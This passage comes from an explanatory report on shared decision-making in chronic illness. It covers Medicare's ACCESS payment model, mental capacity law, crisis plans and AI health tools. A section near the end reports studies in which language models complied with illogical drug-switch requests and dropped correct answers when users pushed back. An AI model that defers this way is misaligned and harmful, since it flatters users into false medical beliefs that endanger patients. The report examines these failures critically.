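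Their example is Alex, a fictional 16-year-old with chronic kidney disease. A kidney specialist and a dietitian checked the case for realism. The clinic prescribes a strict low-salt diet, and Alex and his parent agree without raising any concerns. At school, he finds reading labels tedious and refusing his friends' snacks lonely. His parent asks a chatbot for meal plans, but the plans don't suit the family's budget, food traditions or school timetable. Alex starts eating crisps after practice, the family plays down the lapses, and at the next visit the clinic learns only that he hasn't kept to the diet.

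Chung and colleagues analyse this with a theory of teamwork from aviation, in which team members need to notice the relevant facts, understand what they mean, and foresee what will happen next. In Alex's case, the doctor knows the blood pressure, the parent knows the meals, and Alex knows about lunch with his friends, but nobody knows all of this. The doctor wants to protect Alex's kidneys, the parent wants him to be safe, and Alex wants a normal life. They never discuss how to balance these aims.

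As a remedy, Chung and colleagues propose an assistant that works for everyone involved. Before a visit, it would help Alex record his meals and the situations he finds hardest, and it would summarise these for all three. During the visit, it could show how his blood pressure might change if he followed the diet always, mostly or rarely, but the doctor and the family would still make the decisions.

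Nobody has yet tested the proposed design with users, and the case supports only part of the argument. The chatbot didn't cause the family's disagreement, which already existed when they left the clinic. Its meal plans failed because they were generic, and a better assistant that knew the family's budget and timetable might fix that while still serving only the parent. The case does support the point that even excellent private advice leaves the doctor unaware that the diet has become the family's main source of conflict.

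However, patients may hide things if everything they record is shared. Alex may stop recording the crisps he eats if he knows that his parent and doctor will see the entries. The bus driver might hide a spell of low blood sugar if she thought she could lose her licence over it. A shared assistant therefore needs a private space as well as a common plan. It could help Alex work out what he wants to raise, then ask him before passing it on. If Alex and his parent want different things, it should tell them both that they disagree and leave them and the doctor to resolve it.

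### Who gets paid to follow up

Clinics have known about collaborative care for more than twenty years, but Schillok and colleagues say it is still rarely used, partly for lack of resources. In the United States, follow-up is uneven even among accountable care organisations, groups of doctors and hospitals that are responsible for the cost and quality of their patients' care. *Use of Evidence-Based Practices for Care Management Among Medicare Accountable Care Organizations* (2026) reports a 2022 survey in which 74% of these organisations usually or almost always phoned patients within 72 hours of discharge from hospital, but managed chronic conditions much less thoroughly. Staff have no discharge date to prompt a call when a patient slowly gets worse at home.

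Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over, is now trying to pay for results instead of visits. Its ACCESS model, which started on 5 July 2026 and will run for ten years, pays organisations a fixed amount to manage a patient's condition using technology. It covers four groups of conditions, including diabetes with heart and kidney disease, and depression with anxiety. PALTmed (2026), a medical association, reports that by April Medicare had accepted more than 150 organisations, most of which had never served its patients. NCPA told pharmacists in *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026) that in November Medicare was sending patients letters about the model.

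CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, sets out the rules in its *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications*. Software can deliver treatment directly if a clinician oversees it. Each organisation must enrol in Medicare and name a physician as medical director, who is responsible for the quality of care and for a written safety plan that includes escalation. An AI company can therefore receive the money only by becoming a healthcare provider or working for one.

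CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* allows an organisation to earn up to $420 in the first year and $210 in each later year for a patient with diabetes, and up to $180 and $90 for a patient with depression. Medicare pays 80% of these amounts and the patient pays 20%, which the organisation may waive. Medicare pays half of its share in monthly instalments and withholds the rest until the year is over.

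To receive full payment, an organisation needs at least half of its patients to meet all their targets. For patients with diabetes, these include an HbA1c below 7.5% or a fall of one percentage point, and a systolic blood pressure below 130 mmHg or a fall of 15 mmHg. If only 40% of patients meet all their targets, the organisation receives 80% of the full payment. It can also lose money if too many patients start similar treatment elsewhere.

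These amounts leave little room for staffing. At an assumed $50 an hour, the 200 hours a month calculated earlier would cost $120,000 a year for 1,000 patients.

| Condition | Most that 1,000 patients can bring in | Share spent on answering alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, first year | $420,000 | 29% |
| Diabetes, later years | $210,000 | 57% |
| Depression, first year | $180,000 | 67% |
| Depression, later years | $90,000 | 133% |

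IMPACT already cost an estimated $553 per patient per year in 2002, according to Wellbery in *Tips from Other Journals*. An organisation that gets $180 can't afford that programme, so it has to automate much of the care manager's work and hope that patients still benefit as much. Medicare pays for collaborative care separately. But if a patient in the ACCESS depression programme starts collaborative care with another provider, CMS counts it as substitute care, and it reduces the organisation's payment when more than 10% of its patients receive such care.

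The 50% threshold also gives organisations a financial incentive to concentrate on patients who are already close to their targets, whereas a care manager looks first for those who aren't improving. An organisation with 1,000 patients earns no more for helping the 501st to reach her targets. CMS has softened this incentive. It counts patients who drop out as failures, sets targets that allow for a bad starting point, and will publish each organisation's results. But an organisation can still give up on its hardest cases without losing income.

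A fixed target may also conflict with a shared decision. If the bus driver joined at 65 and was still driving, she and her doctor might accept an HbA1c of 7.8% to avoid low blood sugar. Unless she had started at least a full point higher, she would count as a failure, even though her treatment was achieving what she wanted.

Her own doctor has a smaller part in ACCESS. If she consents, the organisation must make a good-faith effort to send the doctor an update within 10 days of starting care, within 30 days of the end of the year, and within 10 days of transferring her to another clinician because her needs have become too great. The doctor can bill about $30 for reviewing an update and noting any action, up to about $100 a year. CMS encourages other messages but doesn't require them, partly to avoid sending doctors too many alerts, so an organisation could change her blood pressure drugs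 in March and her doctor might not hear of it until the following winter. She could also have one organisation for diabetes and another for depression, each with its own app, which is the fragmentation that Chung and colleagues describe. She would need one person who sees both lists, but ACCESS doesn't pay anyone specifically to do this.

*CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that ACCESS will also cover heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease from spring 2027. The current rules require patient engagement but don't specify the type or intensity of check-ins, except that they must be clinically appropriate. An organisation could therefore offer heart failure patients something like TIM-HF2, with doctors on duty at night, or something closer to Tele-HF. A service like Tele-HF is far cheaper to run, so CMS will have to set payment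 and targets for heart failure that make one like TIM-HF2 worth paying for.

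## When to step in against a patient's choice

A care manager who phones between visits will sometimes learn that a patient has made a choice the team thinks will harm her. Suppose the bus driver now needs insulin but has stopped taking it because she read that it causes blindness. What her clinicians may do depends mainly on whether she is able to make this decision and whether anyone else is in danger.

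### Unwise choices and incapable ones

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets the test of decision-making capacity. A person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves her unable to do any one of four things:

- understand the relevant information
- retain it long enough to decide
- use or weigh it in deciding
- communicate the decision by any means

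The law presumes that adults have capacity, so anyone who doubts a patient's capacity has to show that she probably lacks it. Before concluding that she does, they must take all practicable steps to help her decide, such as using simpler language. They also can't treat her as incapable merely because her choice is unwise.

The test applies to one decision at one time, and the impairment can be temporary. On Monday the woman might calmly refuse a higher dose of insulin and give her reasons. On Tuesday her blood sugar might drop so low that she becomes confused, insists she is fine and pushes away a glass of juice. She would probably be capable of making the first decision but not the second, and she could decide for herself again once her blood sugar recovered.

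Weighing is the hardest of the four to judge. In *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v. C and V*, the English judge MacDonald (2015) ruled on the case of a woman known as C, who had damaged her kidneys by taking an overdose. One of her doctors put the chance of her kidneys recovering at 85% to 95%, but without dialysis in the meantime she would probably die within days. She refused dialysis because she found it painful, feared needing it for life, and did not want to grow old, be poor or lose her "sparkle".

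Two experienced psychiatrists thought C couldn't weigh her good prognosis because she kept dismissing it. The judge disagreed, because C had acknowledged several times that she might recover and her doctors had been less consistently hopeful than the psychiatrists assumed. In his view, she had considered the prognosis and given it no weight, which is different from being unable to weigh it. She could therefore refuse treatment, though her doctors could keep trying to change her mind.

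*University Hospital Foundation Trust v AI* (2022) concerns a man with the initials AI who also resisted dialysis. Because of schizophrenia, he firmly believed his kidneys were healthy and the hospital was stealing his blood. Assessors found he lacked capacity because his delusions prevented him from weighing the evidence that he was ill.

The bus driver's belief about insulin is also false, but it came from a website rather than an impairment, so she still has capacity. She needs better information.

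If two psychiatrists and a judge can disagree about C, a chatbot shouldn't decide such cases from a patient's messages. It could help document the assessment, though. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *A capacity masterclass from MacDonald J* describes a 2023 case in which the same judge asked assessors to briefly record the decision in question, the information the person needed, how they explained it to her and the result. A tool that explains treatments can store much of this.

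### Seven steps, from informing to overriding

Clinicians have many options between accepting a choice and overriding it. The table lists them from least to most intrusive.

| Step | Example with the bus driver | What justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Correct the claim about blindness and explain what stopping insulin will do | She can't weigh facts she doesn't have |
| Explore reasons | Ask what worries her and what has become easier without insulin | The team may be able to remove the obstacle |
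| Recommend | Tell her which treatment the clinician would choose, and why | She came for an expert's opinion |
| Persuade openly | Argue the case and offer to discuss it again | Serious harm is likely, and she can see the attempt and resist it |
| Decline to take part | Refuse to prescribe something useless in place of insulin | Clinicians answer for what they prescribe |
| Alert others | Tell the licensing authority if she drives when unfit | Other people are in danger, the law requires it, or she lacks capacity and is at risk |
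| Override | Treat her low blood sugar while she is too confused to decide | She lacks capacity, and treatment is in her best interests |

Clinicians don't always have to start at the top of the table. If a patient is unconscious, they treat her at once. Greater danger to the patient doesn't by itself justify moving down the table, since C could refuse treatment that would probably have saved her life. The Mental Health Act is an important exception, because it lets doctors in England and Wales detain some people and treat their mental disorder even if they have capacity.

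The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, covers the middle steps in *Decision making and consent*. If a patient's choice seems out of character, the doctor can check that she understands it. If she asks for treatment that the doctor thinks won't serve her needs, the doctor should explore her reasons before declining, then explain the refusal and mention her right to a second opinion. Doctors who decline for moral rather than medical reasons must not let their objection keep the patient from appropriate care, according to *Conscientious objection* from the MDU, which advises doctors on legal problems.

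Alerting others takes away her privacy, so it needs a stronger reason. Under the GMC's *Disclosures for the protection of patients and others*, doctors should usually respect a capable adult's refusal to let them share information if it puts nobody else at risk, even if the patient could die. They can make an exception when other people face death or serious harm. If the bus driver has passed out from low blood sugar but still drives, the doctor should first try to persuade her to stop. If that fails, according to the MDU's *The other side of confidentiality*, the doctor should contact the licensing authority promptly and tell her beforehand where it is safe and practicable. If she refuses insulin and risks only her own eyesight, the doctor should keep that confidential.

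### Motivational interviewing

Arguing with patients often makes them defend what they are already doing. The psychologist William Miller described an alternative, motivational interviewing, in 1983 and developed it with Stephen Rollnick. The clinician asks open questions, restates what patients mean and asks permission before giving advice, so that patients state their own reasons for change.

For example, a nurse might ask the woman how important protecting her eyes is to her, on a scale from 0 to 10. If she answers 6, the nurse asks why she didn't say 3. The woman then has to explain why her eyesight matters, whereas asking why she didn't say 10 would have prompted her to explain why it doesn't matter more.

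In 2013 Brad Lundahl and colleagues pooled 48 randomised trials of motivational interviewing in medical settings, with about 9,600 patients. The odds of a good outcome were about one and a half times as high as in the comparison groups. Results were promising for drinking, smoking and body weight, but weaker for self-care, which is what the bus driver needs help with. The trial in heart failure and lung disease found no effect on activation, which is another reason to keep expectations modest.

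The method is also less open than argument, because a patient may not notice that the questions lead in one direction. Leading her this way is acceptable when she has said she wants to protect her eyes but keeps missing doses. It is much harder to justify when she is choosing between two reasonable drugs, where the clinician should stay neutral. Software could use these techniques every day, with a record of which appeals have worked on her before, so it should tell her when it is using them to change her mind and stop when she asks.

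### When doctors resist a request for a caesarean

Clinicians who follow these steps can still come into open conflict with a patient. In *Caesarean section on maternal request*, Fredriksson, Holmström and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 Swedish obstetricians, midwives and neonatologists about women who ask for a caesarean without a medical need. Swedish law does not let women choose how to give birth. Under current guidance, doctors should agree if a woman's reasons are compelling enough and she still wants the operation after receiving information and an offer of support. Those reasons can include severe fear of birth but not practical planning.

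Most of the professionals agreed that a woman has the right to decide about her own body, but they didn't think this right includes surgery without a medical reason. They told women about risks in later pregnancies and operations, and some women experienced this as persuasion or intimidation. The warnings may have been accurate, but they were harder to ignore because they came from the people who would decide on the request. Some clinics also took longer to decide so that they could offer support and try to guide the woman towards a vaginal birth. This delay adds to the pressure because the birth can't be postponed.

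The rule that patients can refuse treatment but not demand it is easiest to defend when a doctor's refusal leaves the patient as she was. A pregnant woman has to give birth somehow, so refusing her a caesarean means she must have the vaginal birth she fears. One midwife said that a woman who chose pregnancy must accept its consequences. An obstetrician thought that women should get to choose because they carry the burden of reproduction.

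Asking for reasons sometimes revealed a problem with the service. Women had heard that wards were short of staff, and one obstetrician admitted that it was hard to honestly promise them the support they would need. Having a midwife stay with a woman would address that fear better than another talk about scar tissue.

To avoid arbitrary decisions, some clinics decided as a team, so that a persuasive or well-read woman would not have an advantage over a quiet one. Many also used "birth contracts", in which the woman agrees to try a vaginal birth and the staff agree on when they will switch to a caesarean. This gives her some control without either side having to give in completely, though staff can depart from the contract in an emergency.

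Fredriksson and colleagues interviewed no patients, so their study can't show how often women felt intimidated. But it suggests that AI tools should limit how often they repeat a warning. If a chatbot repeated an accurate warning every time a patient opened it, the repetition would become pressure. The chatbot should give the warning once, check that she has understood it, and raise it again only if the facts change or she asks.

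### Plans made while well

People in a mental health crisis may refuse help that they would want when well. A joint crisis plan lets them state in advance, together with their clinicians, how they want to be treated. The usual test of such plans is whether they reduce involuntary psychiatric admissions.

*Randomised Controlled Trial of Joint Crisis Plans to Reduce Compulsory Treatment* (Barrett, Waheed and colleagues, 2013) describes CRIMSON, the largest of the three trials below, which included 569 people in England with a history of relapsing psychotic illness. A specially trained nurse first took each patient through a menu of things to include in a joint crisis plan. At least a week later, the patient, the nurse, the psychiatrist and the care coordinator met to agree the plan, and the patient could bring a friend or relative. After nine months the nurse offered to update it.

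| Trial | People | Follow-up | Compulsory admission with a plan | Compulsory admission in the control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier English trial | 160 | 15 months | 13% | 27% |
| CRIMSON | 569 | 18 months | 18% | 20% |
| French trial | 394 | 12 months | 27% | 40% |

Thornicroft, Farrelly and colleagues (2013), in *Clinical outcomes of Joint Crisis Plans to reduce compulsory treatment*, found that the plans had no significant effect on compulsory admissions in the CRIMSON trial (odds ratio 0.90, 95% confidence interval 0.58 to 1.39), although patients' relationships with staff were slightly better. With 20% of the control group admitted, that interval corresponds to about 13% to 26% in the plan group, so the trial did not rule out a useful benefit or some harm.

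Teams also carried out the plans poorly. Some combined the planning meeting with a routine review that took little account of what the patient wanted. *Advance decision-making in mental health* attributes the better result of the earlier trial to clinicians' commitment, since most of the local teams knew the nurse who ran the meetings. This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the fact, and small trials also produce more chance successes.

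*Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière et al., 2022) reports the French trial, in which people who had lived through mental illness helped patients write the plans. The idea was that patients would feel less pressure from a peer than from a clinician. Of the 196 patients offered this help, only 55% completed a plan and only 29 used one in a crisis. The difference in compulsory admissions was about 25 people, so the plans alone could explain it only if nearly every plan used prevented an admission. Time with a peer worker probably helped too.

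*Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* cites two meta-analyses in which advance statements reduced compulsory admissions by 25% and 23%. It is therefore worth offering patients a plan written in advance with clinicians who intend to follow it, though a plan that nobody reads in a crisis probably achieves little.

### Should people be able to bind themselves?

A patient can change her mind about an ordinary crisis plan during the crisis. In a self-binding directive, she consents in advance to compulsory admission and treatment under conditions she describes, and *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that she can't revoke the directive once those conditions arise. Such directives are also called Ulysses contracts, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

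Someone with bipolar disorder might write, "If I sleep three hours a night for four nights and start giving money away, take me to hospital whatever I say." She wants help before she loses her savings, but doctors may not have legal grounds to detain her that early.

Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, asked people with the condition what they thought of these directives. Of the 565 who gave clear reasons, 82% favoured self-binding, mostly because illness distorts their thinking. Another 12% rejected it, many saying that their thinking when unwell was still valid or that self-binding could violate their rights. The overall response rate was under 6%, so the percentages may not represent everyone with bipolar disorder. But the answers show that some people affected by compulsory treatment want to be able to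 request it, which counts against the UN disability rights committee's view that such treatment always violates rights.

The strongest objection is that the earlier a directive takes effect, the more harm it prevents, but the more likely the patient is to still have capacity. If she does, enforcing the directive means treating a capable adult against her will because of something she wrote last year. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* raises this problem for contracts that doctors would enforce while the patient is most likely legally competent. A safer rule is to assess her capacity quickly when early signs appear, and to enforce the directive only if she has lost capacity. Under this rule, she would not get some of the early help she asked for.

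The law on self-binding directives varies by country. The Netherlands provides for them explicitly, but legal authorisation can take more than four weeks, which defeats the purpose of acting early (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023, *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*). German law doesn't let patients set their own conditions for compulsory treatment. England and Wales have no specific provision, though doctors can take a directive into account when they decide whether to detain someone. Scholten and colleagues also compared the views of patients, relatives and professionals, who worried less about philosophy than about practical problems, such as whether staff could find the document in a crisis.

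### AI tools that agree too easily or misjudge urgency

AI tools can fail at the mildest steps in the table by accepting a false claim they could have corrected. In 2025, Shan Chen and colleagues asked five language models to tell people to switch from one drug to another for safety, although both names referred to the same drug. The models could match the names, so they could have recognized that the request made no sense. OpenAI's GPT models still complied every time, and the most resistant model, a version of Meta's Llama, complied 42% of the time. The models refused far more often when the researchers told them they could refuse and prompted them to recall the facts first.

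In another 2025 study, Aaron Fanous and colleagues asked three chatbots mathematical and medical questions and then disputed their answers. The chatbots changed their answers in 58% of cases. Most changes corrected a wrong answer, but in about 15% of all cases a chatbot replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the rates are out of date, but the tests are still useful for new versions.

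A tool can respect a patient's decision without accepting the reason for it. If a patient writes, "Insulin causes blindness, so help me tell my clinic I'm stopping," the tool should correct the claim and ask what worries her. If she still wants to stop, it should help her write the message, because the clinic needs to know.

AI health tools can also misjudge urgency. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls a February 2026 study in Nature Medicine the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 60 cases, varied each in 16 ways and compared the tool's 960 answers with the judgement of three physicians. The AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that the tool recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies and too much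 in 65% of non-urgent cases.

The missed emergencies included diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. A woman who has stopped her insulin could develop it within days. The tool advised an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours instead of a trip to the emergency department, according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*. Ramaswamy said that the tool did well with textbook emergencies such as stroke but struggled when the danger was less obvious. Medical Economics reported that the tool sometimes mentioned the warning signs in its explanation but still advised waiting. A fixed rule that sends any patient with certain signs to emergency care, regardless of what the model concludes, could catch some of these errors.

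The 960 answers come from only 60 cases, so the figure for emergencies depends on a small number of them. Written cases also differ from conversations, where a tool can ask questions but users leave things out, as they did in Bean's study. The researchers tested the version available soon after the January launch, months before OpenAI opened the feature to US adults generally. The results show why a developer should test unclear emergencies separately from obvious ones, but they don't give today's error rate.

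### When an alarm should reach someone else

The same test found the tool's suicide crisis alerts inconsistent, according to *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*. In May 2026 OpenAI began letting adult users nominate one other adult as a trusted contact, who has to accept (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and encourages her to get in touch herself. Trained staff then review the situation, aiming to do so within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason and suggests checking in, but includes no details of the chat.

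This is close to a crisis plan because the user agrees to the alert while she is well, but it is not self-binding because she can remove the contact at any time, including during a crisis. Delaying the removal would protect someone whose illness makes her push people away, but it would endanger someone whose contact has become abusive. Immediate removal seems the better default, with a delay only for users who ask for one.

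Human review matters because true crises are rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 messages come from someone in a crisis. A detector catches 90% of these (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 98% of the others (its specificity):

- correct alarms: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- missed crises: 100 − 90 = 10
- false alarms: 99,900 × 0.02 = 1,998

Only 90 of the 2,088 alarms, or 4%, are correct. The detector would need a specificity of about 99.9% for half of its alarms to be correct. The share of correct alarms also depends on who uses the tool. In a service for people with severe depression, where 1,000 messages in 100,000 might signal a crisis, the same detector would give 900 correct alarms and 1,980 false ones, so 31% would be correct.

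If reviewers confirmed 90% of the correct alarms and dismissed 95% of the false ones, they would pass on 81 correct alarms and about 100 false ones in the original example. More than half of the contacts would still result from false alarms, and the service would miss 19 crises instead of 10.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the tool does when it raises one. If it only asks the user whether she is thinking of killing herself, 1,998 people get a question they didn't need, and most will suffer little harm. If it messages a relative without consent, it exposes something private about each of them, and some will stop confiding in the tool or in anyone else. The GMC asks doctors to weigh harms of this kind, including the loss of trust, before they break a confidence. Its guidance doesn't bind software companies, but the reasons behind it apply at least as strongly to a system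 that can make the same mistake thousands of times a day.

An automatic alarm alone should never justify contacting a third party without the user's consent. The tool should first ask the user directly, offer a crisis line and suggest someone she could call. After human review, it can notify a person she chose in advance. If she has not given prior consent, a human reviewer should contact someone only when there is strong evidence of immediate danger to life and asking her is impossible or has failed.

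Suppose she writes that she has just swallowed sixty tablets and then stops replying. Nobody can assess her capacity while she is silent, and waiting may kill her. If the reviewer can find out where she is, calling an ambulance is reasonable. She may later refuse treatment, as C did, but by then a doctor can talk to her and assess her capacity.

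## Changing the division of responsibility over months and years

In an emergency, other people may have to make a patient's decisions for a few days, but a month later she may want nearly all of them back. Long-term illness brings similar changes more slowly. The bus driver might learn to manage her own blood sugar, then have a bad winter and stop looking at her readings. A tool that fixed its level of help when she signed up would sometimes do too much for her and sometimes too little.

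Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Longitudinal Health AI Agents*, propose how to design tools that keep up with such changes. The Columbia University team drew on about 40 earlier studies of clinical care, health tracking and interactive software design. They object that developers often treat long-term support as a memory problem. A chatbot that stores and summarises old conversations can remind the bus driver that she had nausea in March, but it may still fail to connect the nausea with her decision to stop the injection, or to check whether the replacement drug is working.

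### Four layers and their checks

The framework has four layers. Coherence is a consistent account of the patient's history and of who does what in her care. Continuity means returning to unfinished business and keeping daily advice in line with long-term goals. Adaptation means changing the advice, and the assumptions behind it, when circumstances change. Agency concerns who takes the initiative and who has authority. Lin and colleagues divide each layer into dimensions and suggest a check for each one. These are the checks for the first three layers, in plainer words.

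| Layer | Dimension | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | History | Do later answers make accurate use of earlier events and reasoning? |
| Coherence | Organisation | Can the tool find out who is responsible for what, without contradicting itself? |
| Coherence | Relationship | Do its tone and way of working stay predictable? |
| Coherence | Persistence | Do established facts stay the same until someone explicitly revises them? |
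| Continuity | Follow-up | Does it return to unresolved concerns without the patient having to explain them again? |
| Continuity | Alignment | Does short-term advice stay linked to her long-term goals, even when the goals change? |
| Continuity | Accountability | Does it take partial progress and setbacks into account instead of starting again? |
| Adaptation | Responsiveness | Does the advice change soon after a real change, but not after a passing one? |
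| Adaptation | Personalisation | Does the advice fit her preferences, routines and past responses as these develop? |
| Adaptation | Reflexivity | Does it correct wrong assumptions about her and then behave differently? |

Persistence and reflexivity can conflict. Suppose the bus driver skips three evening walks in January because she is working late shifts, but the tool records that she dislikes exercising in the evening. If the tool keeps this belief, it will give her poor advice all year, but if it revises its beliefs too readily, it will discard true ones. Lin and colleagues suggest labelling each belief as tentative or confirmed and recording its basis. The tool would then store "skipped three evening walks, reason unknown" and ask her why.

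The agency layer deals most directly with responsibility.

| Dimension | Example with the bus driver | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | She tells the tool to stop suggesting walks on working days | Can she change, override or contest its advice, and does that affect later advice? |
| Transparency | The tool shows which readings led to a proposed dose and how sure it is | Can she see and evaluate its reasoning, inputs and uncertainty? |
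| Emancipation | It prompts her less as she learns to handle high readings | Does her reliance fall appropriately while her health stays as good or improves? |
| Proactivity | It contacts her after four days without a reading | Does it act in time and in line with her goals, without intervening too much? |

Lin and colleagues think a tool's cumulative effect on agency matters more than the user's choice to accept or reject each suggestion, which is how designers usually think of agency. A tool that always defers to the patient can overburden her when she is tired or ill. If it always directs or flatters her, she may come to depend on it too much. She could accept sensible suggestions for a year, with no harm on any single day, and end up less able to manage without them.

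### Heart failure, endometriosis and anxiety

Lin and colleagues illustrate the framework with three conditions. In the weeks after a hospital stay for heart failure, small lapses can quickly make a patient seriously ill, and the warning signs are fairly clear, so the tool starts directive. It compares the patient's weight, symptoms and medication with the discharge plan, checks in often, and flags combinations such as missed doses and rising weight. The clinician can see the same timeline and the reasons for each alert.

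Once the patient is stable, the tool cuts back its routine check-ins but still flags important changes. If the clinician changes the treatment or a target, the tool revises its advice to match. Over time it moves towards joint planning by reviewing trends with the patient, pointing out which habits are helping, and suggesting when a pattern might justify a call to the clinic. In week one it might tell him to phone the clinic that day because he has gained two kilograms. By month four it might show him the same gain and ask what he thinks he should do, provided it still tells him to call if he decides to wait. The case doesn't specify who answers an alert at night, which seemed to matter in the heart failure trials.

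Endometriosis, a chronic inflammatory condition that causes pelvic pain and fatigue, has no comparable thresholds or recovery schedule. Patients spend years trying treatments that take weeks or months to evaluate, and many become experts in their own illness. The tool keeps track of theories about a patient's symptoms, for example that her pain gets worse two days before a period if she has slept badly. If a treatment stops working, the tool should check whether the theory is wrong before attributing the failure to her not following the plan. It gives more structured guidance when symptoms flare up or confuse her, and leaves more to her as she learns to recognise patterns. Her goals may also change, for example from reducing pain to having a child.

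Anxiety and depression can affect how much a patient is able to decide, sometimes from one day to the next. Lin and colleagues propose that the tool simplify its messages during periods of distress and encourage contact with a clinician. They also warn that taking away all of a patient's choices can make her feel helpless.

More controversially, they suggest that the tool could track patterns in her decision-making capacity over time. The tool could use a record of when she copes well with choices to set how many options it offers at once. But that record would be a poor reason to take a choice away from her, because it can't replace an assessment of her capacity to make that particular decision.

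### What supports the framework

Lin and colleagues didn't build a system or collect data, and their three cases are hypothetical. They also don't specify what counts as passing their checks, so two evaluators could read the same year of messages and disagree about whether the tool intervened too much.

They write that clinical work on shared decision-making, patient activation and collaborative care stresses that effective care depends on "explicit negotiation of responsibility". Neither of the two papers they cite strongly supports this claim.

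*A systematic review of chronic disease management interventions in primary care* (Reynolds, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) covered 157 studies of care for physical conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. It sorted the programmes by which parts of the Chronic Care Model they used and counted how many had statistically significant benefits. Support for self-management improved physical measures such as blood sugar in 32 of the 52 studies that reported them. Changes to how care was delivered did so in 18 of 22. These changes include giving tasks to different members of staff, so they come closest to the subject of Lin's claim, but the review did not test whether negotiating those roles with patients helps.

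Counting significant results is also crude, because significance depends on the size of the trial as well as the size of the benefit. A useful benefit in a small trial may therefore count as a failure. The review excluded mental health, so it provides no evidence about the anxiety case or most trials of collaborative care.

In the other paper, *Chronic illness management* (2003), Rothman and Wagner argued that the quality of chronic care depends mainly on how a health system organises it, and less on whether the doctor is a specialist. This is a good reason to plan follow-up, but it doesn't address who should negotiate what with the patient.

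Lin and colleagues could have found better support for explicit negotiation elsewhere. Charles and colleagues made agreement between doctor and patient part of their definition of a shared decision, and in TASMIN-SR patients and GPs agreed in writing who would change the drugs and when. However, TASMIN-SR did not compare a negotiated plan with the same plan given to the patient without negotiation. Explicit negotiation is sensible, and patients have a moral claim to it, but these sources don't show that it improves health.

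### Making a decision and carrying it out

A patient may sincerely agree to a negotiated plan but be unable to keep to it at home. *Autonomies in Interaction* (Arrieta Valero, 2019) distinguishes decisional autonomy, the capacity to choose a treatment, from executive autonomy, the capacity to carry out that choice over time. Some patients can explain their treatment clearly and leave the clinic convinced that they will follow it, then find that they can't. Doctors tend to assume that patients who abandon treatment have refused or misunderstood it.

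The example is psoriasis, a chronic skin disease that many patients treat with creams. By the estimates Arrieta Valero cites, nearly half of patients never buy the product their doctor prescribes, and up to 70% of those who buy it don't use it as instructed. That could leave as few as 15% who use it properly:

50% × 30% = 15%

Herlitz, Munthe and colleagues (2016) make a similar argument about teenagers with diabetes in *The counseling, self-care, adherence approach to person-centered care and shared decision making*. They think standard shared decision-making can undermine its own goals because it assumes abilities many patients lack. In a related poster based on films of 12 consultations, Herlitz and Munthe contrast a teenager at the clinic, reasoning slowly about past readings with help and without distractions, with the same teenager outside, deciding in a second when a friend suggests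 skipping lunch.

They name three things that help patients make these quick decisions well: making the goal their own, noticing when a moment calls for a choice, and feeling good when they keep to the plan. For the bus driver, the goal might be to keep driving. The moment might be nine in the evening, when she comes off a late shift hungry and the canteen has only chips. She could decide beforehand to bring food on those days. Her doctor can't be there when she packs her bag, but the tool could send a reminder to her phone at noon.

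The evidence is limited, because 12 filmed consultations can show what clinicians neglect but not whether patients would do better with a different approach. Herlitz and colleagues also accept that their approach may put less emphasis on autonomous, rational decisions in the clinic. That is easier to defend for a 15-year-old who is still learning to take responsibility than for a 58-year-old woman. With an adult, the tool should try to change her habits only if she has asked it to, in a calm conversation where she could have said no.

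As with a low activation score, the tool should ask about money and time before it concludes that she needs help with willpower.

### What happens when people use AI for a long time

Evidence on AI use over months is limited, and much of it comes from outside medical treatment. In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) followed 25 patients in China for four weeks. The patients, whose conditions ranged from a perforated eardrum to breast cancer, kept diaries of their chatbot use and doctor visits. Of 587 entries, 478 involved only a chatbot, 80 both a chatbot and a clinician, and 29 only a clinician.

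Some patients' relationship with the chatbot changed within those weeks. A woman with kidney stones at first saw the chatbot as a machine that recited rules, but by her 25th entry it felt like an old friend. Patients also used chatbots to reconsider what doctors had told them. One woman decided to have a single course of a treatment after a chatbot warned that more could damage tissue, and her doctor later agreed that the plan was workable. Another turned down a same-day surgery slot so she could discuss the operation with the chatbot and her family.

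Cao and colleagues call this new confidence "fragile agency" because patients may challenge a doctor based on advice they can't evaluate. They also worry that a reassuring answer could delay urgent care and that patients could become dependent. These fears are reasonable, but the study didn't measure how often any of this happened or whether anyone's health suffered.

The diaries probably overstate ordinary use as well. The participants were 25 years old on average and used to AI, and the researchers excluded ten people whose entries were too brief or irrelevant. The researchers also paid $1.50 for each valid entry but nothing for days without a consultation, which gave participants a reason to consult something every day.

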